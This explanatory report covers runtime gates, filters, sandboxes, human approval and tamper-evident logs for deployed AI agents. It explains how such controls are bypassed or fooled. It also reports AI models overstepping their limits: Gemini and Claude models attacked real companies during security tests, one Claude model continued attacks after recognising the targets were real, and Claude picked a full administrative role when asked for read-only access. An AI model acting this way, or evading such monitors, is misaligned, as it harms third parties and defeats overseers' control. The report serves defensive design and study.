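# Execution-boundary controls for deployed AI: what runtime gates and logs can and cannot govern

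## The layers around a deployed model and who controls them

Execution-boundary controls are the gates and logs that organisations place around an AI model in use. The execution boundary is the set of points where requests enter the model and where its answers or proposed actions go out to take effect. A gate is software that allows, changes, pauses or blocks a request, an answer or a proposed action. A log is the record of those requests, answers and actions, and of what the gates did with them.

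Companies increasingly connect language models to systems that issue refunds, change prices or send email. A gate can stop a wrong refund before any money moves, and it can be installed without altering the model. The developer is the organisation that trained the model or built the AI system (EU law calls the supplying party the provider). It chooses the training data and method long before a gate runs, and the gate receives neither. This matters when something goes wrong, because the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, often controls the gates but seldom the training.

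### From training data to a tool call

A language model learns from examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first gather an immense amount of training data from across the internet, then clean and filter it. The model is a network of small calculating units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first round of training takes weeks or months and produces a file of weights that encodes patterns from the examples, including patterns nobody wanted. The file contains no written rules, so a person can't remove an unwanted pattern by finding and deleting a line.

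Fine-tuning is further training on a more specific set of examples, such as a large body of medical scans, and it changes the weights again. Inference is the use of the model after training. Someone sends a request, and a computer passes it through the weights to produce an answer. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights, but it produces a second set of numbers, the activations, while the model runs. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

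An agent is a system in which a model chooses a series of actions and software tools carry them out. The model itself can only produce output. A tool call is output in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as an address and a message for an email tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other code reads the call, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then produces another call or a final answer. Until the operation runs, the action is only a proposal, and a gate can hold it.

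An agent's execution path is the series of steps it takes on a task. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, note that two runs of the same agent on the same task can follow different paths. They have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands.

### The route of one job application

In an invented example, an employer uses a hiring assistant, an agent that reads applications, selects candidates for interview, updates a database and sends emails. Two groups of 1,000 equally qualified people apply, and the agent selects 300 (30%) from group A and 220 (22%) from group B. The employer didn't ask for this difference, which comes from patterns in the model's training data.

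A recruiter, the user, tells the assistant to process the morning's applications. The request goes first to the application layer, the ordinary software behind the recruiter's screen, which the employer runs or rents. This layer holds more context than any other: the recruiter's identity, the vacancy, and each applicant's file and its stage in the process. It uses this context to assemble the model's input, which also includes standing instructions and a list of available tools.

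The employer normally also runs the gate between that software and the model. The gate receives the full text of the request, and might remove a home address or reject a CV that contains hidden instructions for the model. The request then goes to the model, which often runs on the developer's servers. Those servers receive the text that the employer's software sent and little else about the employer's business. Only the operator of those servers could also record the model's activations.

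The model returns a tool call to set the status of applicant 4127 to "interview". Before anything changes, a second gate receives the tool's name and inputs and, if the employer built it that way, the execution path so far and the recruiter's permissions. Some gates apply fixed rules to the call, and others use a second language model. If the gate allows the call, the employer's code updates the database and reports success to the model, which then returns a call to email the applicant.

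The employer or one of its suppliers runs the database and the mail server, the outside systems at the end of the route. These systems receive a command from an account authorised to give it, but ordinarily nothing about how the model arrived at the choice. A single application can cross the boundary many times in this way, and each organisation on the route can log only what passed through its own part.

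### Wide and narrow uses of "execution boundary"

The term "execution boundary" is new, and some writers use it more broadly than others. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026) use it for the whole layer between what an agent proposes and what a platform carries out. They distinguish an agent's raw decision from the executed decision, and in their model only the executed decision changes the platform's state. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) puts the boundary between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened".

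*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents work, uses the phrase more narrowly for a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent can read, write and modify. In *Boundary as an Execution-Time Primitive for AI-Assisted Software Development Governance*, Tsai (2026) uses "task execution boundary" to mean the set of actions that an agent may take on one job. For example, a ban on changing files outside a certain folder would help define this boundary.

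The sandbox fits fairly easily into the wide sense of "execution boundary" as one of several controls there, and "sandbox" is the clearer word for that control. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for programmers, separates the sandbox, where the agent's commands run, from the harness, which makes the model calls, routes the tool calls, and handles approvals and tracing. Suppose the hiring assistant writes a small script to extract text from a CV. The script runs in the sandbox and cannot open the payroll folder. A rejection email goes through the harness and an email tool that the employer has approved, so the sandbox does not restrict it.

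### Three ways to obtain a model

Where the employer can put a gate depends on how it got the model.

| Layer | Model behind a developer's interface | Open-weight model that the deployer runs | Finished agent from a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data and method | Developer | Developer | Developer of the underlying model |
| Model internals in use | Developer or cloud host | Deployer | Vendor or its model supplier |
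| Gate on requests and answers | Deployer, alongside any filters of the developer's | Deployer | Mostly vendor |
| Gate on proposed actions | Deployer, except for tools on the developer's servers | Deployer | Vendor inside the agent; deployer at its own systems |
| Permissions on the employer's database and email | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

When an employer uses a model through the developer's API, it sends requests over the internet and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The employer has firm control over the model's actions as long as its own code runs the tools. This is the usual arrangement, and Anthropic reports that the vast majority of tool-use traffic on its platform goes to tools that customers define and run themselves. But Anthropic's web search and code execution tools run on its own servers. The server can run several searches before the employer's software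 receives any response, so a gate in the employer's code comes too late to stop them. An employer that wants to approve each search beforehand would have to supply its own search tool or leave search switched off.

A cloud company can add another layer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives customers access to models through a service called Bedrock, where either the customer's code or Bedrock itself runs the tool. Gates and logs may then be split among the employer, the cloud host and the model's developer, and someone has to establish which of them could have stopped a given action.

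Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The deployer runs the model on its own machines or on rented ones, so it can put gates wherever it likes, fine-tune the model and record activations. This is the most control a deployer can have without training a model from scratch, but it does not extend to the training data. The weights do not come with a list of the examples used to train them. Some developers are open about how they build their models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds disclosure of training data limited and inconsistent across the field. The deployer also takes on work that a developer's servers might otherwise do, such as filtering, because the download does not include the filters on those servers. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than those of a model hosted by its developer, and the developer cannot recall downloaded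 copies if it later finds a fault.

A deployer has the least control over a finished agent. Many employers would buy a hiring assistant from a vendor that may have built it on another company's model. The employer sees applications go in and shortlists come out. The vendor may well have built checks into the agent, but Kaptein and colleagues call such checks self-regulation and argue that nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent.

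The controls built into agent products vary widely. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found substantial built-in sandboxing in OpenHands and Codex, a sandbox in Claude Code that the user has to switch on, and none in Aider and OpenClaw. These are programming tools, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about hiring products, but it suggests that buyers should ask what controls are included. Even with a closed product, the employer keeps strong control over the agent's access, because the agent needs accounts on the employer's database and mail server. The employer decides what those accounts may do and can place its own gate in front of them.

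### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out the logic of such checkpoints more than fifty years ago, for a different kind of untrusted program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The danger was that a legitimate user might write a program to take over the machine. Anderson's panel based its solution on the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses.

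The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The hiring assistant's row would have "read" under applications, "write" under interview status, and nothing under payroll.

Anderson required that the mechanism always be invoked, that it be tamper-proof, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The HIS 635, a commercial computer of the day running the GCOS III operating system, met none of these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check during most of the operating system's work on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and people who tried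 to break in as an exercise had succeeded a number of times.

AI agents raise the same three difficulties in new forms. A gate that inspects tool calls covers only the actions that an agent declares, as *Kairos* (2026) observes. If the agent declares "run this script" and the script opens a network connection, the gate is never invoked for that connection. *Kairos* therefore describes a lower-level monitor on all traffic in and out of the agent's isolated environment. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines a reference monitor with a sandbox. Each command runs first in a disposable copy of the file system, and its effects are applied to the real file system only if they comply with the policy, the rules that the gate applies.

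If a gate runs in the same program as the agent, an agent that can write code could, in principle, tamper with the gate or bypass it. This is a reason to run the gate separately.

The reference monitor appeals for AI largely because it must be small enough to test completely, which a large language model is not. People need to trust only the monitor, not the program it watches. A gate with a page of fixed rules can be small enough, but one that relies on a second language model cannot. Even the design of Sistla and colleagues, which has machine-checked proofs about its policies, relies on the assumption that the operating system's kernel, the network proxy and several other components work correctly.

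Anderson acknowledged that the concept did not cover user identification or the physical security of the machines, among other things. The mechanism itself is also limited. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) groups reference monitors with firewalls as mechanisms that work only from the steps of an execution as they happen. This group excludes tools that analyse a program beforehand to work out everything it might do.

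### Least privilege

A reference monitor enforces whatever permissions are in its table, so whoever writes the table needs a principle for deciding which permissions to grant. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. The paper's main reason for this is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Restricting permissions also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine if someone misuses one.

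For an agent, this means withholding a tool, which is much safer than telling the model not to use it. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites tests with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When only written instructions restrained the model, the rate of unauthorised tool calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Adding a list of permitted tools to the instructions lowered it to between 4% and 37%. When separate software filtered the tools before the model received them, the rate was zero. That zero is almost guaranteed by the design, but the other figures show how little a deployer can rely on instructions alone.

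The employer in the hiring example could give the assistant an email account that can write only to current applicants and database access that covers only interview status. The employer loses nothing by blocking access to payroll. But the assistant's job is to select candidates, so least privilege leaves that permission in place, and the gap between 30% and 22% remains.

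## How gates check requests, answers and actions

A gate makes a decision about each request, answer or proposed action. Gates on text mostly do this by estimating how likely a passage is to break a rule. Gates on actions can also use the agent's identity and earlier steps, so they can enforce rules that a check of a single message could not.

### Text filters

A text filter checks requests before they enter a model, or answers after they leave it. The simplest filters search for fixed patterns, such as the layout of a credit card number. Less precise rules need a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a text is to break the rule. Scores usually run from 0 to 1, and the gate acts when a score passes a threshold.

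Anthropic uses filters of this kind to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe several versions. One component, a linear probe, computes its score with very little arithmetic:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are activations that the model has already computed for the conversation so far. The w's are weights that the probe learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. During training, the team averaged the sum over a run of neighbouring words so that a single odd word would not get a whole conversation marked as harmful. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses the model's activations. A deployer that uses the model through an API can't build one, since the activations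 stay on the developer's servers, but it can run a separate classifier on the text.

Someone then has to choose the threshold. A low threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues started from the number of refusals they would accept. For their main comparisons, they set the threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then paid people to attack the filter to find out how much protection it gave at that threshold.

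The rate of false alarms has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier version that refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 sampled real conversations, or about 19. The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial where flags didn't affect users' conversations. That figure includes correct flags, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic.

Much of the saving in compute comes from using two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little compute, screens everything, and passes suspicious conversations to a slower, more accurate one. It can be oversensitive because it refuses nothing itself. In one version, about 10% of traffic went to the slower classifier. Judging each answer together with the request that produced it also helped. Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against a filter that worked this way, compared with 13 in 695,000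 against a pair of filters that judged requests and answers separately. Determined people can still evade such filters, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even with error rates this low, most alarms can be false, because few requests break the rule. Suppose a model receives a million requests and 100 of them break a rule. A filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones (0.5% of 999,900). Fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct, and 10 of the rule-breaking requests still get through.

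Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.05%, still leaves about 500 false alarms and the same 90 correct ones, so more than five in six alarms are wrong. Correct alarms would outnumber false ones only if the traffic changed or the filter were much better.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the gate blocks every flagged request, it turns away 5,000 people who did nothing wrong. If staff instead review each alarm for two minutes, they work for about 170 hours to find 90 violations. A second automatic check takes far fewer resources, so designers like to put a lightweight, oversensitive filter before a more thorough one. In the hiring example, it might be better for a filter that looks for hidden instructions in CVs to send flagged CVs to a recruiter than to reject them, since most of the flagged applicants would be innocent.

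A text filter, however accurate, also can't detect violations that depend on the agent's earlier actions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that it can find a social security number in an email but can't detect that the agent read confidential files from a restricted database just before sending it. Reading the files and sending the email may each be allowed, but doing both is a violation.

### A score for each proposed action

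Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for rules about actions. Each policy is a function that takes four inputs and returns a number from 0 to 1, which stands for the probability that carrying out the proposed action would violate the policy:

π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The letter j numbers the policies. A is the agent's identity and anything the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner. P_i is the execution path up to step i, including the input and output of each completed step. The proposed action is s\*, which has a type (say, "send email") and an input (the address and the message), but no output because the action hasn't happened yet.

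Σ is the shared state, a record the gate keeps across all the organisation's agents. Suppose the employer uses one agent to arrange adjustments for disabled applicants and another to select candidates, and wants to keep medical information out of selection. If the first agent passes its notes to the second, both may have stayed within their own permissions. A gate can detect the problem only if its record covers what both agents have handled.

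The function must always give the same score for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later recompute the decision. For most policies, the gate can keep a short running summary instead of rereading thousands of steps each time. The summary might record the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps so far. Some policies depend only on the agent's identity, and the gate can apply those before the task starts.

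| Policy | Inputs it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | Identity, type of action | 0 if the tool is on the agent's list, otherwise 1 |
| Approval before outside contact | Identity, path, proposed action | 1 if a high-risk agent proposes an outside action with no approval on its path |
| Sensitive data | Path, proposed action, shared state | For an outside action, highest sensitivity read so far divided by the maximum |
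| Information barrier | All four | 1 if the agent has handled data from one side and the action involves the other |
| Limit on steps | Path | Rises in a straight line, reaching 1 at the maximum number of steps |

The gate combines the scores into one:

v = 1 − Π(1 − π_j)

Here Π means "multiply together for all policies". Each term 1 − π_j is the chance that the action complies with policy j, so the product is the chance that it complies with all of them. Subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that it violates at least one.

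Suppose the hiring assistant has read an application containing a medical note, which the employer rates 3 out of 5 for sensitivity. The assistant then proposes an email to an address outside the company. The sensitive-data policy returns 3/5 = 0.6. The step limit returns 0.1 because the assistant has taken 20 of its 200 permitted steps. If every other policy returns 0, v = 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64.

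The employer decides what happens at each level of v. Kaptein and colleagues describe three outcomes. "Pass" lets the action go ahead. "Steer" pauses the agent while the gate adds a hint to the model's input, asks a person for approval or alerts someone responsible. "Block" stops the action and ends the task as a failure. If the employer passes everything below 0.3 and blocks everything above 0.8, a score of 0.64 leads to steering, and a recruiter might read the email before it goes out.

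The 0.6 in this example depends on what the assistant has read, not on what the email contains. An ordinary interview invitation would get the same score as a message with the medical note pasted into it. An employer that used this policy alone would pause many harmless invitations, so it would probably want to add a filter on the email's text.

Ordinary access control is a special case of the same function. It uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 if the action is permitted and 1 otherwise. If any policy returns 1, v equals 1, so the other policies cannot override a ban on a tool. But the hiring assistant is permitted both to read applications and to send email. Access control returns 0 at both steps, so it does not stop the assistant from emailing the medical note outside the company.

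A prompt instruction never to email medical information makes such an email less likely, but it is not a policy in this sense because it produces no score and does not stop the email if the assistant proposes one anyway.

The precision of 0.64 is misleading, though, because the formula gives a true probability only if violations of the different policies are independent. Two policies that respond to the same fact will count it twice. Twenty policies that each return a mild score of 0.05 also produce a combined score of 0.64, although none of them indicates much of a problem. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that large sets of policies can interact in this way, and advise running a new policy in a mode that only records its scores before letting it stop anything.

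No one has calibrated the scores. If they were calibrated, about 60% of the actions that scored 0.6 would be violations, but the 0.6 here is just a ratio of two labels that the employer chose. Calibration would need execution paths in which people had marked the real violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say that this data doesn't yet exist at the necessary scale. Kaptein and Khan also have a commercial interest in the approach through their affiliation with Kyvvu, a company whose product applies the framework. The paper reports no experiments. The execution path is still useful without calibrated scores, because most of the policies that organisations want are yes-or-no rules, such as "no outside email without an approval", which need the path but no probabilities.

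### Testing a gate on tool calls

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built and measured a gate in *AEGIS*. A programmer adds two lines of code to the agent's software, which then intercepts every tool call and sends it to a separate server while the agent waits. The server extracts all the text in the call's inputs, including deeply nested text. It checks the text against 22 patterns of known danger, such as attempts to reach password files, and then applies the deployer's own policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

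Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test. It also stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them database searches with an "or" in their conditions. On a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model commonly takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

The 48 out of 48 result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Yuan and colleagues selected the attacks from documented techniques and the gate's patterns cover the same kinds of technique. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, a perfect result would be compatible with a gate that misses about 6% of them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants and does not protect against calls that bypass the intercepting software. *Auditable Agents* (2026) concludes from the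 results only that checking actions before they happen is practical with acceptable overhead, and explicitly does not conclude that one such layer makes agents safe.

A gate that wrongly stops 1.2% of harmless tool calls would interrupt an agent about 12 times on a task with 1,000 such calls, if harmless calls in practice resemble those in the test.

In tests with less obvious attacks, the gate in *Parallax* (2026) blocked 277 of 280 attacks in its normal setting and allowed all 50 legitimate actions. The three attacks it missed were all ambiguous, including a file deletion that the gate's evaluator rated as low-risk. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also stopped 18 of the 50 legitimate actions (36%).

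*AIRGuard* (2026) tested a gate on AgentTrap, a broader set of attacks. Eight attacks still succeeded against an agent built on one OpenAI model and nine against an agent built on another, while two competing defences let through between 17 and 24. In most of AIRGuard's failures, the gate did not classify the decisive action as dangerous.

A gate can also compare an agent's sequence of actions with past legitimate runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, Agent-Sentry. It reportedly stops 94.3% of otherwise successful prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has planted in material the agent reads, and lets 95.1% of harmless runs through.

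### Credentials and sandboxes

All of these gates depend on what the agent declares or has already done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) divides them into call checks, which examine a single tool call, and history-based checks, which examine how calls relate. It adds execution confinement, a group of controls, including sandboxes, that govern what a tool does while it runs.

*AgentBouncer* (2026) tests a control of this kind with an agent that fixes software. At the end of a job, the agent runs a tool called "validate_patch" to check its work. An attacker has tampered with the tool, but its name and inputs look routine. AgentBouncer checks the tool's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network, and can refuse a harmful one while the tool runs. Defences that received only the agent's own steps could not block such attacks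 without refusing most tool calls.

This closer control caused few harmless tool calls to fail. AgentBouncer wrongly denied something during 3.42% of them, but only 0.25% failed as a result, because the programs usually carried on without what they had been denied. Nearly four-fifths of the mistaken denials were for a single system file that programs often open. Thirty-six attacks still succeeded, two of them because the gate reused an earlier decision to allow something.

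Systems usually enforce least privilege through credentials, which work even when a gate misreads an agent's action. A credential is a password, key or token that proves a program's authority, and a scoped credential works only for particular operations. If the hiring assistant's token covered a single vacancy and expired on Friday, the database would refuse any change outside those limits, even if every gate allowed it.

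It is hard to decide in advance what a task requires. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that makes a plan from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything that an outsider could have planted. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan and sends only the calls that depart from it to a slower reasoning model. Agents do overreach in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and a gate stopped Claude when it chose a role with full administrative control.

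Isolation also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. For example, a hiring assistant that can't reach the mail server can't invite anyone to an interview, so the employer would have to open one route, to its own mail server, and keep the others closed.

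### Human approval

Most action gates can pass a hard case to a person. In Aegis, the agent stops completely while a reviewer decides. The reviewer sees the name of the tool, its full inputs and the reasons for the warning, then clicks "allow" or "block". The software checks for an answer every two seconds for up to five minutes.

Kaptein and colleagues treat an approval as a step on the execution path that later policies can check for, rather than as a complete control. The reviewer judges one action when the agent proposes it, but the violation may have happened ten steps earlier. A large group of agents can also produce more requests than anyone can read properly.

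Evidence suggests that people are poor at catching dangerous permission requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests, though this is weak evidence because most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers in which the text of one request changed partway through a session to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

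Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked on an artificial project where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. The artificial setting is a less convincing explanation for the decline over a session, which is known as approval fatigue.

According to the same source, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to exercise more judgement when they are asked bigger questions less often. If so, the employer should ask a recruiter to approve a proposed shortlist, with the files attached, rather than each of several hundred database updates.

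The classifier that replaces the human also makes errors. Anthropic says that some actions, such as reading files, skip the check. The rest go to a fast filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, which the company treats as harmless, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine cases. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

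Anthropic also limits what the classifier sees. The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to talk the classifier into approving an action, and removes the results that tools return because an attacker may have planted instructions there. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where the agent found a detail, such as the identifier of a job the agent is trying to cancel.

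An outside test found much higher error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tried the system on tasks such as clearing out old files, varying how specific the instructions were. It missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and wrongly stopped 19.8% of the others. This is a second-hand account, another Claude model did the first round of labelling, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Still, the gap between 17% and 81% shows how much a published error rate depends on the cases tested. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature in isolated environments when it launched.

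### When the gate breaks, or has nowhere to go

The computer running a gate can crash or lose its connection, so the deployer has to decide beforehand whether the gate will then fail open, letting actions through unchecked, or fail closed, stopping them. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls, and they want a gate timeout to count as a "block".

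If a gate fails closed, an outage at the gate also stops the work. If the hiring assistant's gate goes down just before a deadline, no application moves until someone repairs the gate or processes applications by hand. The employer therefore needs a spare gate or staff who can do the job. Similarly, after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's coding agent asks the user, and the process ends if there is no user to ask.

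Enforced compliance, as Kaptein and colleagues call it, is Anderson's old requirement that nothing can bypass the monitor. Under voluntary compliance, the agent's own software calls the gate and could skip the call, so the gate may usually work well, but there is no guarantee that it will check every action.

Some vendors of ready-made agents don't let the customer add a gate and provide only a log of what the agent did. The customer can still check the log against the policies a gate would have enforced. A check at noon may show that the agent emailed a medical note at nine. The customer can then raise an alarm and withdraw the agent's credentials, but can't recall the email.

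### The Gemini security tests

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Google confirmed the incidents in September, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). An outside firm, Irregular, was running a "capture the flag" exercise in which the model had to retrieve information from a fictional company inside a closed environment. But the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the test machines were connected to the internet. Gemini got into one company's systems by guessing passwords and into the other two with working credentials it found in a public repository.

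Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to internet access that the firm had unintentionally made available, and to a human oversight in choosing the fictional name. It doesn't mention Gemini, but a spokesperson told Sabin that the Gemini cases involved the same security issues as incidents with other companies' models. Irregular's chief executive later said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Some coverage instead called the incidents a breakout, including TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, which says Gemini bypassed the test's safeguards.

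Claude models from Anthropic, another Irregular customer, had also attacked real organisations from Irregular's test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest list of missing controls. According to the report, carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The prompt falsely told Claude that it had no internet access and put no limits on where it could search. The false statement could not block the connection, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

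The developers had also switched off some of their usual safeguards because tests like these are meant to measure what a model can do without them. Containment then depends entirely on the surrounding environment. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks.

Google emphasises that Gemini stopped in all three cases, but that is not a reliable control. In the same test environment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in four runs that its target was real and continued the attack each time. Searching the records afterwards did not find everything either. Anthropic first reported three incidents after scanning about 141,000 runs, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

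Monitoring such a test is hard because the base-rate problem is extreme. Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A model in a hacking test is meant to behave like an attacker, so an ordinary security monitor flags nearly everything it does. Blocking every address outside the test network avoids the need to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. The firm maintains, however, that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, because the attackers they imitate use the internet.

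## What logs record and what an auditor can establish from them

When a rejected applicant complains a month after the decision, a gate can no longer help, and an auditor has to work from the log. The auditor may be a regulator, an outside firm or the employer's own staff. How much they can establish depends on what the employer chose to record and whose software wrote the entries.

### The fields of a useful record

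A log entry needs enough detail for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct the action. The entry for one rejection email from the hiring assistant might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What the auditor can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Hiring assistant 2.4, acting for recruiter 17 | Which software acted, and for whom |
| Inputs | Application 5310, job requirements | What information the agent had |
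| Action and arguments | Send email; recipient and full text | Who received what |
| Result | Mail server accepted the message | Whether the action took effect |
| Policy version | Rejection policy, version 3 | Which rule applied that day |
| Gate decision | Held for approval, then allowed | Whether a gate checked the action |
| Approval | Recruiter 17 approved this recipient and text | Whether a person agreed beforehand |
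| Time and task number | 4 March, 10:02:14; task 881 | The order of events, and which entries belong together |

IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, sets out minimum fields for agent logs, including the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the authorisation decision and the time. The list leaves out the arguments (the values the agent passes to the tool). An auditor who has only a log entry that reads "send email, allowed" can't tell who received the email. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, criticises a September draft for the same omission.

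The IETF draft is stricter about approvals. If a recruiter clicks "approve" in the agent's own window, the agent's software writes the record of that click. Under the draft, the click counts as authorisation only if the agent ties it to a grant, a permission that a separate authorisation server issues and others can verify.

### Hash chains and signatures

Anyone with write access to an ordinary database can change earlier entries, often without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one letter of the file produces a very different hash.

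*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, builds its chain by numbering the entries and computing a hash for each:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of entry n)

Here hₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. The software stores both hashes with entry n.

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 from "no approval" to "approved". A checking program recomputes h₂ and finds that it differs from the stored value. The employee could replace the stored h₂ too, but entry 3 contains the old h₂, so the program would find a mismatch there. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute every hash from h₂ to the end of the log.

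Someone who controls the whole log can quickly rewrite the chain, or cut off the last hundred entries and leave a shorter chain with no breaks. An operator can make such changes detectable by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, because a rewritten or shortened chain will no longer contain the hash that the outsider holds. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that without such a copy, nobody can detect a complete rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log on the operator's own systems still requires others to trust the operator.

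A digital signature adds the signer's identity. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. The logging software hashes an entry and signs the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those contents. But if the employer holds the private key, it can rewrite the log and sign the new version.

A signature alone doesn't prove when someone made it, so *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, adds a timestamp from a trusted service. *Auditable Agents* points out that a signature protects a log only after it is signed, so a signature added in June can't show that nobody changed the entries in May.

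Neither method shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log was complete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with the coding agent Aider. They added a hash chain to the log kept by its harness, the software that runs the agent, and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

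Logs can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs with one OpenAI model, and the saved records showed no sign of it.

Careful reviewers find only some of these problems. Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people to find the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. The human panel flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

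### A second record

Comparing two independent records worked much better. The test environment kept a separate log that the harness did not control, recording all traffic with the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Anything missing from the agent's log was an omission, and anything that appeared only there was an invention or alteration. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 altered records. Its only warnings about 84 unaltered records were for events that SWE-agent had in fact left out.

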